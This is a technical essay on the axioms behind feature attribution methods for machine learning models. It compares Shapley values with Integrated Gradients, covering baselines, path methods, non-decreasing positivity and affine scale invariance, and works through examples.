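# Which axioms should a feature attribution method satisfy, beyond those of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values?

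## What an attribution is, and the axioms of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model. The model takes in many features (the pixels of an image, the words of a question, the income and age of a loan applicant) and returns a number, such as the score of the label "fireboat" or the estimated risk of default. An attribution gives each feature a signed score for how much it contributed to that number. Dozens of methods compute attributions, and two methods often give quite different scores for the same output of the same model.

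One way to choose among attribution methods is by axioms. An axiom is a property that a method must have for every model and input in a stated class, and a characterization is a theorem that exactly one method, or one family of methods, satisfies a given set of axioms. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients (IG) owe much of their standing to such theorems. Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) later proposed IG for neural networks. The axioms behind the two methods are nearly the same, but the methods give different scores even for a function as small as $x_1^2x_2$, so choosing between them requires something beyond the shared axioms.

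### Dividing a difference

Most attribution methods try to divide the difference $f(x)-f(x')$ among the $n$ features, where $f$ is the model, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is the input to explain, and $x'$ is a second input called the baseline. They use a baseline because when people say that a cause produced an outcome, they have in mind what would have happened without the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black image as the baseline for image classifiers and the all-zero embedding vector for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network).

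The most obvious use of attributions is debugging. In one of their case studies, a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. This looked wrong, and the researchers traced it to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with the features of atom pairs. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, the researchers found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. Outside the laboratory, a retina specialist may want to know which lesions drove a predicted disease grade before trusting it in a borderline case, and a rejected loan applicant may want to know what counted against them.

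Nobody can look up the correct attribution, though. One test scrambles the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's output falls, but the output may fall only because the scrambled image resembles nothing in the training data. Another measures how much of the total score lies inside a box a human drew around the object. This fails when the model relies on the surroundings, as when a leaf helps it recognize a cabbage butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that distinguished errors caused by the altered data from those caused by the model or by the attribution method.

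Better tests have since appeared. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes two. One retrains the model after removing the high-scoring features. The other plants a known shortcut in the training data and checks whether it gets a high score. The planted shortcut is about as close to ground truth as anyone has come, but it only covers cases where somebody built the answer in. It also can show that a feature deserves a high score without showing whether that score should be 0.5 or 0.67. Attribution methods still disagree widely. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

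### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley posed the problem in 1953 for groups of people who earn something together. Let $N=\{1,\dots,n\}$ be the players and let $v(S)$ be what the group $S\subseteq N$ can earn without the others, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. How should all $n$ players divide $v(N)$? His answer gives player $i$

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

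The bracket is the amount $i$ adds by joining the group $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive in a random order. So the Shapley value of $i$ is the average amount $i$ adds on arrival, over all $n!$ orders.

Four axioms uniquely determine this formula. The shares sum to $v(N)$ (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get the same share (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy). The shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each game (linearity).

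Later characterizations reuse the idea of this uniqueness proof. For every nonempty set $T$ of players, define the unanimity game $u_T$, in which a group earns 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ never add anything, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry. These shares sum to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets $1/|T|$. The $2^n-1$ unanimity games form a basis, so every game is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. Linearity therefore fixes the shares in every game.

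Suppose player 1 alone earns 3, player 2 alone earns 1, and both together earn 10. This game is $3u_{\{1\}}+1u_{\{2\}}+6u_{\{1,2\}}$. Player 1 gets $3+3=6$ and player 2 gets $1+3=4$. Averaging over the arrival orders gives the same answer, since player 1 adds 3 when first and 9 when second, for an average of 6.

To apply this to a model one has to turn $f$ into a game, which means deciding what the model outputs when only some of the features are present. The rule that decides it is the value function. The simplest rule sets the absent features to their baseline values:

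$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})-f(x').$$

The result is the baseline Shapley value, a name introduced in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). A different rule averages the model's output over the data, given the values of the features that are present, and leads to the conditional Shapley value. Each rule defines a game to which Shapley's theorem applies, but the theorem doesn't help us choose between the games.

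### Integrated Gradients

The other approach starts from linear models. If $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$, practitioners look at the products $w_ix_i$ to find out what drove an output. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but its gradient at the input gives a slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ for each feature, and multiplying that slope by the feature's value looks like a reasonable substitute.

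The gradient method fails even on a network with a single unit. Take $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have caused the rise, but the slope at $x=2$ is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ a score of zero. This violates the property that Sundararajan and colleagues named sensitivity(a), which requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. The failure is common in practice because the outputs of trained networks tend to flatten out where their predictions are confident.

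Their second requirement, implementation invariance, is that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. This rules out several methods that pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. Let $f=x_1x_2x_3$, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Two networks can compute $f$ by grouping the multiplications differently, and Deep SHAP gives the scores $(1/4,1/4,1/2)$ for $(x_1x_2)x_3$ but $(1/2,1/4,1/4)$ for $x_1(x_2x_3)$.

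IG passes both tests by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from baseline to input. In the one-unit example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so the integral is $1/2$. Multiplying by the factor of 2 in front gives a score of 1, which is the full change in $f$. In general the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. It holds because, by the chain rule, the sum of the integrands, each multiplied by its factor $x_i-x_i'$, is the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature differs and the output changes,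 that feature's score must equal the whole difference. In practice a computer approximates the integral by a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference.

IG does not exist for every function and pair of inputs. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, the partial derivatives are undefined everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, because $x_1=x_2$ there.

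The straight line is one curve among many. A path method replaces it with some other curve $\gamma$ from baseline to input and adds up each feature's share of the output change along the way:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x,x')=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. Every path method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. To single out the straight-line path, Sundararajan and colleagues added symmetry, which requires two features to get equal scores if they are interchangeable in $f$ and their values equal each other in both the input and the baseline. They claimed that IG is the only path method with this property, but other researchers found counterexamples, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients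 Attribution Method*.

### Two vocabularies for one list

Game theorists and machine learning researchers mostly use different words for the same requirements. IG with the baseline fixed at zero demand is an older method that economists call Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, a rule for charging the users of a joint project. The baseline Shapley value likewise extends the Shapley-Shubik cost-sharing rule.

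| Term | Requirement | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ | Efficiency; local accuracy (in the SHAP paper); summation-to-delta |
| Dummy | A feature on which $f$ does not depend gets zero | Null player; sensitivity(b) |
| Linearity | The scores for $af+bg$ are $a$ times those for $f$ plus $b$ times those for $g$ | Additivity, for the case of a plain sum |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | Symmetry-preserving |
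| Sensitivity(a) | If only one feature differs and the outputs differ, it gets a nonzero score | None; completeness implies it |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | None; cost-sharing theory takes it for granted, since its rules act on the function itself |

Shapley's axioms are about the game $v$, whereas the requirements in the table are about the model $f$. This difference doesn't matter with the baseline value function. If $f$ ignores a feature, switching that feature from its baseline value to its actual value never changes the output, so the corresponding player adds nothing to any group. With the conditional value function, however, the player can still add something to a group, and the ignored feature can get a nonzero score, if the feature is correlated with one that the model uses.

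In the 2017 SHAP paper, which popularized Shapley values for machine learning, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee dropped symmetry from the list of axioms. They argued that it follows from local accuracy, a condition on missing features, and a monotonicity condition (if a feature adds at least as much to every group in one model as in another, its score is at least as high). Sundararajan and Najmi showed that it doesn't. For example, a rule can fix one order of arrival, say 1, 2, 3, and give each feature what it adds in that order alone. For $x_1x_2x_3$ with all features at 1, the scores are $(0,0,1)$. This rule meets all three conditions but is not the Shapley value. Symmetry therefore has to be on the list, though Sarpong and Commey still include the three-axiom version among the established results.

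### The same axioms, different scores

Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2x_2$, with input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the question is how to divide that 1.

IG integrates along the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$ from $\alpha=0$ to $1$. The slope in the first feature is $2x_1x_2=2\alpha^2$, which integrates to $2/3$. The slope in the second is $x_1^2=\alpha^2$, which integrates to $1/3$. So IG gives $(2/3,1/3)$.

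The baseline Shapley value depends only on the function's values at four inputs. The function is 0 at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and 1 at $(1,1)$. This is the two-player unanimity game, so the attribution is $(1/2,1/2)$.

Both lists sum to 1, and both methods satisfy linearity and implementation invariance. The dummy axiom does not apply, since the function depends on both features, and neither does symmetry, since swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives a different function. So no axiom in the table above rules out either answer.

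For a product of powers with a zero baseline, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides the output among the features in proportion to their exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among all the features that appear. The two rules agree when every exponent is 1, so both give $(1/2,1/2)$ for $x_1x_2$. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) states that when the baseline is all zeros and the input all ones, the baseline Shapley value depends only on the values of $f$ at the corners of the cube between them. It therefore cannot distinguish $x_1x_2$ from $x_1^2x_2$, which are equal at every corner.

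Sundararajan and Najmi describe a construction that turns Shapley values into IG. For two features, it divides the change in each feature into $m$ equal steps, treats each step as a separate player, computes Shapley values for the $2m$ players, and adds up the shares that belong to the same feature. For $x_1^2x_2$, the first feature's share is $2/3-1/(6m)$, which is $1/2$ with one step, $7/12$ with two, and 0.65 with ten, and tends to IG's $2/3$ as $m$ grows. The Shapley value averages over routes along the edges of the cube, on which one feature at a time jumps from baseline to input. With finer steps, the random routes concentrate around the diagonal, which is the path IG uses.

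IG's answer of $2/3$ uses more of the function, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn lean towards calling it more accurate. They find the equal split naive, given that one feature enters the product more often than the other. But IG's answer depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose that $f$ is the price of a square plot of land, $x_1$ is the length of its side and $x_2$ is the price per unit of area. IG assigns $2/3$ of the price to the side. If an engineer feeds the model the area $z=x_1^2$ instead, the function becomes $zx_2$ and IG assigns $1/2$ to the area, though the plot and its price haven't changed. The baseline Shapley value is $1/2$ in both cases. People disagree about whether the scores should depend on how a feature enters the formula or only on what happens when it is present or absent, and more careful computation won't resolve this.

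There are also more than two candidates. Any weighted average of IG and the baseline Shapley value satisfies every axiom in the table, because averaging preserves each of them. With weights of 30% and 70%, the scores are $(0.55,0.45)$. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy Shapley's four axioms when features are continuous.

### Moving the baseline

The next example, from Sarpong and Commey, keeps the method fixed and changes the baseline. Let $f=x_1x_2$ with input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, IG gives $(1/2,1/2)$. With the baseline $(1,0)$, only the second feature changes along the line. The factor $x_1-x_1'$ is zero and the slope in the second feature is 1 throughout, so IG gives $(0,1)$. The attributions sum to 1 in both cases, and the baseline Shapley values equal the IG values for each baseline. The first attribution explains why the output is higher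 than it would be with both features at zero, and the second explains why it is higher than it would be with only the second feature at zero.

All the axioms in the table hold for any baseline, so they don't determine which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this freedom useful. For example, someone who has been refused a loan cannot change their age. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets a score of zero, and the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to features the applicant might change, such as whether they have a diploma.

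The same freedom causes trouble when the baseline is just a default. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. Software often sets the baseline to zero. If a patient's blood sugar were also zero, the factor $x_i-x_i'$ would be zero and the feature would get no score, although such a level is fatal. With a black baseline image, black pixels likewise get a score of zero, even when they make up most of a killer whale.

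The alternative baselines also have drawbacks. The image farthest from the input at each pixel avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy of the input favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise will match the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging the scores over many baselines drawn from a distribution reduces the effect of these chance matches, but it requires choosing the distribution.

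### What the axioms leave open

Besides the baseline, Shapley values depend on the choice of value function. In the example of $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, suppose that both features are 0 in half of the data and both are 1 in the other half. A zero baseline gives the scores $(1/2,1/2)$. Averaging the baseline Shapley value over baselines from the data gives $(1/4,1/4)$, because the model's average output is already $1/2$ and only the remaining $1/2$ is divided between the features. Each pair of scores is the unique Shapley value for its value function. Sundararajan and Najmi, who collected many published variants, wrote that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is a little strong, since the scores are still unique once the value function is fixed, but it is a fair criticism of papers that cite Shapley's theorem and never mention the value function.

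Path methods differ in the path they take from the baseline to the input. The total attribution depends only on these two endpoints, but how it is divided among the features depends on the path. A method may also average over several paths. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with input $(1,3)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, IG attributes everything to the first feature, because that feature is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the total equally, giving $(1/2,1/2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either method over the other somewhat subjective.

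They also argued for IG on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and following even one order of arrival takes 10,000 calls to the network. The Shapley computation also evaluates the network on images that mix black and real pixels, unlike anything in its training data, while IG with a black baseline evaluates it on dimmed copies of the picture. These are decent reasons to use IG on images, but they don't apply to a model with six features, where computing all 64 combinations takes only a moment.

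Sarpong and Commey have since tried to catalogue all such choices across the field. In their taxonomy, from July 2026, a method is a combination of up to five specifications:

- the value function, which fixes what the absence of a feature means;
- the reference, their word for a baseline or a distribution of baselines;
- the path from the reference to the input;
- the perturbation distribution, which fixes the altered inputs on which a method tests the model (LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the outputs on such inputs);
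- the conservation rule, by which methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation pass a fixed total backwards through a network.

They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these specifications. On that view, much of the disagreement that worries practitioners arises because the methods answer different questions. The two scores for $x_1^2x_2$, for example, use the same baseline and differ only in how they treat the points between it and the input. The resulting checklist has ten items that a study should report, including the exact output being explained, the baseline, the value function, the path and the axioms the method satisfies.

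The survey also has a large table showing which methods satisfy which axioms. It is a useful index, but its entries need checking against the definitions. For instance, it marks IG as lacking monotonicity, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG satisfies a version of monotonicity that compares the slopes of two functions. Listing choices also doesn't justify them. A researcher who fills in all ten items has usefully told readers what the scores mean, but may still have picked the wrong baseline for the purpose.

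### Training data and model components

A model's output can be attributed to more than its input features. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three problems. Feature attribution scores the parts of the input, data attribution scores the training examples for their effect on the model's behavior, and component attribution scores parts of the model itself, such as neurons, attention heads or layers. Separate research communities developed the three with separate vocabularies, but the paper argues that they differ much more in what receives the scores than in technique.

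The Shapley value is their clearest case. It needs only players and a function on groups of players. The players are features in SHAP, training examples in Data Shapley, and neurons in Neuron Shapley. Adding up gradients along a path also has counterparts. TracIn, for instance, follows the model through training and adds up how well the gradient from a training example lines up with the gradient from the test example at each step.

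The meaning of a player's absence does change. A training example is absent when the model is retrained without it, so no one has to invent a baseline. But the exact Shapley value requires a new training run for each of the $2^n$ subsets of the training set, so practical methods approximate it. For a neuron, the researcher again has to choose a baseline, because the rest of the network needs some activation from it as input. IG also extends to hidden neurons through a method called conductance, which follows the same straight line from baseline to input and measures how much of the output change passes through each neuron. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer again sum to $f(x)-f(x')$.

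## Non-decreasing positivity and unit invariance: repairing the uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG by claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. Both claims are false as stated. Adding two axioms repairs most of the argument, but the repaired version singles out IG only among methods that use a single path.

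### The theorem from cost sharing

The 2017 paper does not prove that only path methods satisfy the four axioms. It relies on a theorem about dividing the cost of a joint project, proved in Friedman (2004), *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*. There, each agent demands some amount of a service, and $f(x)$ is the cost of meeting the demands $x$. The baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing. Extra demand never lowers the cost, and no agent pays a negative share. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

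Sundararajan and colleagues held that attribution is the same problem as cost sharing, with a different baseline. But a network's output can fall when a feature rises, so an attribution method has to be able to give negative scores. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* that Friedman's theorem covers only methods that never give negative scores, and that more methods satisfy the axioms without that restriction.

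Their counterexample uses $f=x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$, then to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 while $x_2$ rises, rises to 1 with $x_1$, and falls back to 0 as $x_2$ returns to 0. The scores are $(1,-1)$. On a monotone path, $x_2$ cannot change, so the output stays at 0 and the scores are $(0,0)$. Attribution along the non-monotone path satisfies all four axioms, as every path method does, but no average of monotone paths can reproduce its scores.

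Detours can distort the scores much more than this. If the input is $(1,1)$, each clockwise lap around the unit square adds 1 to the score of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from the score of $x_2$. A method whose path makes 100 laps before going up the diagonal gives scores of $(100.5,-99.5)$, which still sum to 1.

Detours also invalidate the argument that completeness implies sensitivity(a). That argument assumes that a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets a score of zero, which Lundstrom and colleagues note is true of monotone paths but not of paths in general. For example, when $f=x_1(1-x_2)$ and the path is the same three-sided one to $(1,0)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 and only $x_1$ differs between baseline and input, but the scores are $(0,1)$.

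Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not. They had to bound the length of the paths, because an average over paths that loop more and more times may not converge.

### Non-decreasing positivity

They repair the proof by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that brings back the missing condition from cost sharing. Call $f$ non-decreasing from baseline to input if its output never falls along any monotone path between the two. The axiom requires that no feature get a negative score for such a function. The reasoning is that if moving features towards their input values never lowers the output, no feature lowered the output by having its input value instead of its baseline value.

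Take $f=x_1x_2$ again, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, and the path $(0,0),(2,0),(2,1),(1,1)$:

| Stretch of the path | Change in output | Feature that moves |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ | 0 | $x_1$ |
| $(2,0)$ to $(2,1)$ | $+2$ | $x_2$ |
| $(2,1)$ to $(1,1)$ | $-1$ | $x_1$ |

The scores are $(-1,2)$. But $f$ never decreases along any monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so non-decreasing positivity excludes this method. $x_1$ gets a negative score only because the path raises it to 2, a value it has in neither the baseline nor the input, and then lowers it to 1.

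Together with linearity, non-decreasing positivity makes a function's behavior outside the box between baseline and input irrelevant to its attributions. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the box. Then $f-g$ and $g-f$ are both zero there, so both are non-decreasing and neither can have negative scores. By linearity, the scores of $g-f$ are the negatives of the scores of $f-g$, so all of them are zero and $f$ and $g$ get the same attributions.

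The axiom doesn't forbid all negative scores. For $f=x_1(1-x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, IG gives $(1/2,-1/2)$, which the axiom allows because the output falls as $x_2$ rises.

With this axiom, Friedman's result carries over. The version that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published in 2025 first covers real-analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes polynomials and networks built from sigmoid units. For these functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if

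$$A(x,x',f)=\int A^{\gamma}(x,x',f)\,d\mu^{x,x'}(\gamma),$$

where $\mu^{x,x'}$ is a probability distribution over the monotone paths from $x'$ to $x$. In other words, the method is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The weights may depend on the baseline and the input, but they must be the same for every model.

The axiom covers only non-decreasing functions, but the proof extends its reach to functions that decrease by adding a steep enough linear function. In the example of $x_1(1-x_2)$, the slope in $x_2$ is $-x_1$, which is never below $-1$ in the unit square. Adding $x_2$ therefore gives a non-decreasing function, and the theorem from cost sharing applies to it. Dummy and completeness give the added function $x_2$ scores of $(0,1)$, which linearity lets us subtract. Since the scores of the sum are non-negative, feature $x_2$ must score at least $-1$ in the original function,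 and $x_1$ at least 0. The two edge paths give the extremes, $(1,-1)$ when $x_1$ moves first and $(0,0)$ when $x_2$ does.

Because the weights can't depend on the model, the theorem excludes methods that adapt the path to the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) proposes a method of this kind to reduce noise in the scores. When the path depends on the model, two models and their sum may have three different paths, so the scores of the two models need not add up to the scores of the sum, and linearity fails.

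### Networks with kinks

Most practical networks contain ReLU or max units, so they are not analytic. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the theorem to networks that combine analytic layers with ReLUs, which also covers max units because $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$. The weights are the same as for analytic functions if the method gives a score for the network at that input and baseline, and if almost every path that carries weight touches the kinks only for a set of times of total length zero. The result therefore does not cover IG for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where IG does not exist. It does cover the Shapley value, which is $(1/2,1/2)$, because the two edge paths touch the kink only at their endpoints.

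Kinks are also a problem for the original proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives a counterexample, Cantor's staircase, which is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Completeness holds for any function whose steepness has a fixed upper bound, if the function is also differentiable at almost every point of the path. Ordinary networks on a bounded range of inputs meet the first condition, but the second has to be checked for each path.

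### An objection from hidden neurons

Lundstrom and colleagues raise a difficulty for requiring monotone paths. In conductance, the version of IG for hidden neurons, the input moves in a straight line, but a neuron's activation can rise and then fall, so the path through the space of activations may not be monotone. Suppose that the output is the product of two neurons' activations, which follow the path in the table above. The neurons' conductances are then $(-1,2)$, the same scores that non-decreasing positivity was meant to exclude. Lundstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that non-monotone paths can be useful.

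I think the axiom still stands for input features despite this. The first half of the network determined the path of the two neurons, and the first neuron really did overshoot as the input changed. For input features, however, the attribution method chooses the path, so a detour to $x_1=2$ gives no information about how the model responds to the move from 0 to 1.

### Where symmetry stops

The claim that symmetry singles out the straight line is partly right. For $f=x_1x_2$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, draw $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. The score of $x_1$ is then the area under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. A path that runs below the diagonal gives $x_1$ less than half the total, which violates symmetry.

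If a path runs below the diagonal in one place and above it in another, the two areas between the path and the diagonal might cancel. The 2017 proof handles this case with a symmetric function that varies only over a stretch where the path lies on one side of the diagonal. Lerma and Lucas made the argument rigorous. Suppose that two features have equal values at the start and at the end of a smooth, strictly monotone path. Then the path gives them equal scores for every function in which they are interchangeable if and only if their values stay equal along the whole path.

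But this covers only pairs of features that are equal at both ends. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$ symmetry requires nothing, even for a symmetric function such as $x_1x_2$. Lerma and Lucas exploited this with a rule that uses the straight line when the features match at both ends and bends the path otherwise. If both features rise from a baseline $p$ to an input $q$, the rule is

$$\gamma_i(t)=p_i+t(q_i-p_i)+t(t-1)D,\qquad D=(p_1-p_2)^2+(q_1-q_2)^2.$$

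The path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ is $(t^2,\,t^2+t)$, with $D=1$. For the function $x_1x_2$, this path gives the scores $(7/6,5/6)$, whereas IG gives $(1,1)$. Both methods satisfy symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas present their paths as monotone, but some are not. For example, on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, $D=4$ and the first feature follows $4t^2-3t$, which falls below zero before rising. The conclusion still holds because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a similar rule, $\gamma_i(t)=x_i'+(x_i-x_i')\,t^{(x_i-x_i')^2}$, whose paths are always monotone.

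Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight-line path. That is sensible advice for practitioners, but a uniqueness theorem has to exclude artificial methods too.

Strengthening the symmetry axiom isn't enough to make IG unique either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried requiring that if two features are interchangeable in the function, swapping their values in both the baseline and the input must swap their scores. Take a method that follows the straight line except from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, where it goes through $(2,0)$, and between the mirror-image points $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$, where it goes through $(0,2)$. For $x_1x_2$, its scores from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$ are $(0,2)$ instead of IG's $(1/2,3/2)$, but it satisfies the stronger axiom because the mirrored problem gets the mirrored scores. The axiom links each problem only to its mirror image, so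 the path between one pair of points can still be unrelated to the paths between other pairs.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Affine scale invariance supplies the missing link. Suppose that a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit, with a baseline of 50 and an input of 68. An engineer rewrites it to accept Celsius, so that the baseline is 10 and the input is 20, and the new model converts these back before doing the same calculation. The axiom requires the attributions to stay the same. Formally, let $T$ replace one feature $x_i$ by $cx_i+d$, with $c\neq0$. Then

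$$A(x,x',f)=A\bigl(T(x),T(x'),f\circ T^{-1}\bigr)$$

whenever all the points lie in the model's domain. The baseline has to be converted along with the input. A default baseline of zero in both versions would compare the input with $0\,^\circ\mathrm{F}$ in one case and $32\,^\circ\mathrm{F}$ in the other, and the axiom doesn't require those attributions to match.

The curved paths of Lerma and Lucas fail this test. Let $f=x_1x_2$ be the energy a heater uses in kilowatt-hours, where $x_1$ is its power in kilowatts and $x_2$ is its running time in hours, and let the baseline be zero for both. If a one-kilowatt heater runs for one hour, the input is $(1,1)$, the path is straight and the scores are $(1/2,1/2)$. If we measure time in half-hours instead, the input is $(1,2)$, the function becomes $x_1x_2/2$ and the scores are $(7/12,5/12)$, so changing the unit of time gives power more of the credit.

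If every feature differs between baseline and input, exactly one affine rescaling of the features takes the baseline to $(0,\dots,0)$ and the input to $(1,\dots,1)$. Affine scale invariance therefore makes the path between any two such points a rescaled copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. On that path all features start equal and end equal, so symmetry keeps them equal throughout, and the path is the diagonal. Reversing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input. Features that don't differ between baseline and input can't change along a monotone path, so they get zero attribution.

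Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a monotone path method satisfying symmetry and affine scale invariance must be Integrated Gradients (IG). Their proof applies to ReLU networks as well as analytic functions, wherever IG exists.

Affine scale invariance cannot replace non-decreasing positivity, though Shawn Xu and colleagues in effect claimed in a 2020 paper that it could. Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample using a path that goes once around the unit square and then up the diagonal, stretched to fit every other pair of baseline and input. The resulting attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. But for $x_1x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, it gives the attributions $(-2/3,5/3)$. The negative value violates non-decreasing positivity, because the function never decreases as either input increases from 0 to 1.

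### One path or many

The Shapley value with a fixed baseline satisfies every axiom discussed so far. Each order of switching features from their baseline values to their input values defines a monotone path, so the average over all $n!$ orders satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. It satisfies symmetry because every order has the same weight. It also satisfies affine scale invariance, because it uses only the model's outputs at combinations of baseline and input values, and changing the units doesn't change those outputs. In the repaired theorem, the restriction to a single path distinguishes IG from the Shapley value.

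Many other methods pass too. For two features, we can construct one by averaging the scores from any monotone curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ with those from its mirror image, rescaling both curves to fit other problems. With the curve $(t,t^2)$ and its mirror image $(t^2,t)$, the scores for $x_1^2x_2$ are $(0.65,0.35)$, between IG's $(2/3,1/3)$ and the Shapley value's $(1/2,1/2)$. In cost sharing, Friedman had shown in a working paper that the scale-invariant methods are those generated by scale-invariant paths, so we should expect a large family once averages are allowed.

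Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify using a single path on the grounds that it takes less computation. With $n$ features, making a bent curve symmetric by averaging takes at least $n$ copies of it, which matters for large images but not for small models. In any case, the amount of computation a method needs has no bearing on whether its scores are right.

Simplicity is another possible reason to choose the straight line, which Sundararajan and colleagues call the simplest path. It leaves the analyst nothing to adjust, but so does the uniform average over all orders.

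Friedman's work on consistency offers a more substantial argument. Roughly, a cost-sharing method is consistent if, once some agents have paid their shares and left, applying the method to the remaining problem leaves everyone else's share unchanged. Friedman shows that Aumann-Shapley, the cost-sharing form of IG, is the only consistent additive method that extends its own two-agent rule to more agents. The two-agent Shapley-Shubik rule has several consistent extensions, only one of which is both scale invariant and independent of the agents' names. So someone who accepts IG for two features has a reason to accept it for any number. This doesn't help in choosing a method for two features, where the methods already give different attributions for $x_1^2x_2$.

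Another argument uses changes of coordinates that mix features. *Interpretability*, an essay subtitled "Integrated Gradients is a decent attribution method", claims that consistency under such changes rules out averages over paths and leaves only the straight line. If this is right, it is a reason to use a single path besides saving computation. However, the proof sketch starts from Friedman's theorem, so it too needs non-decreasing positivity or something like it.

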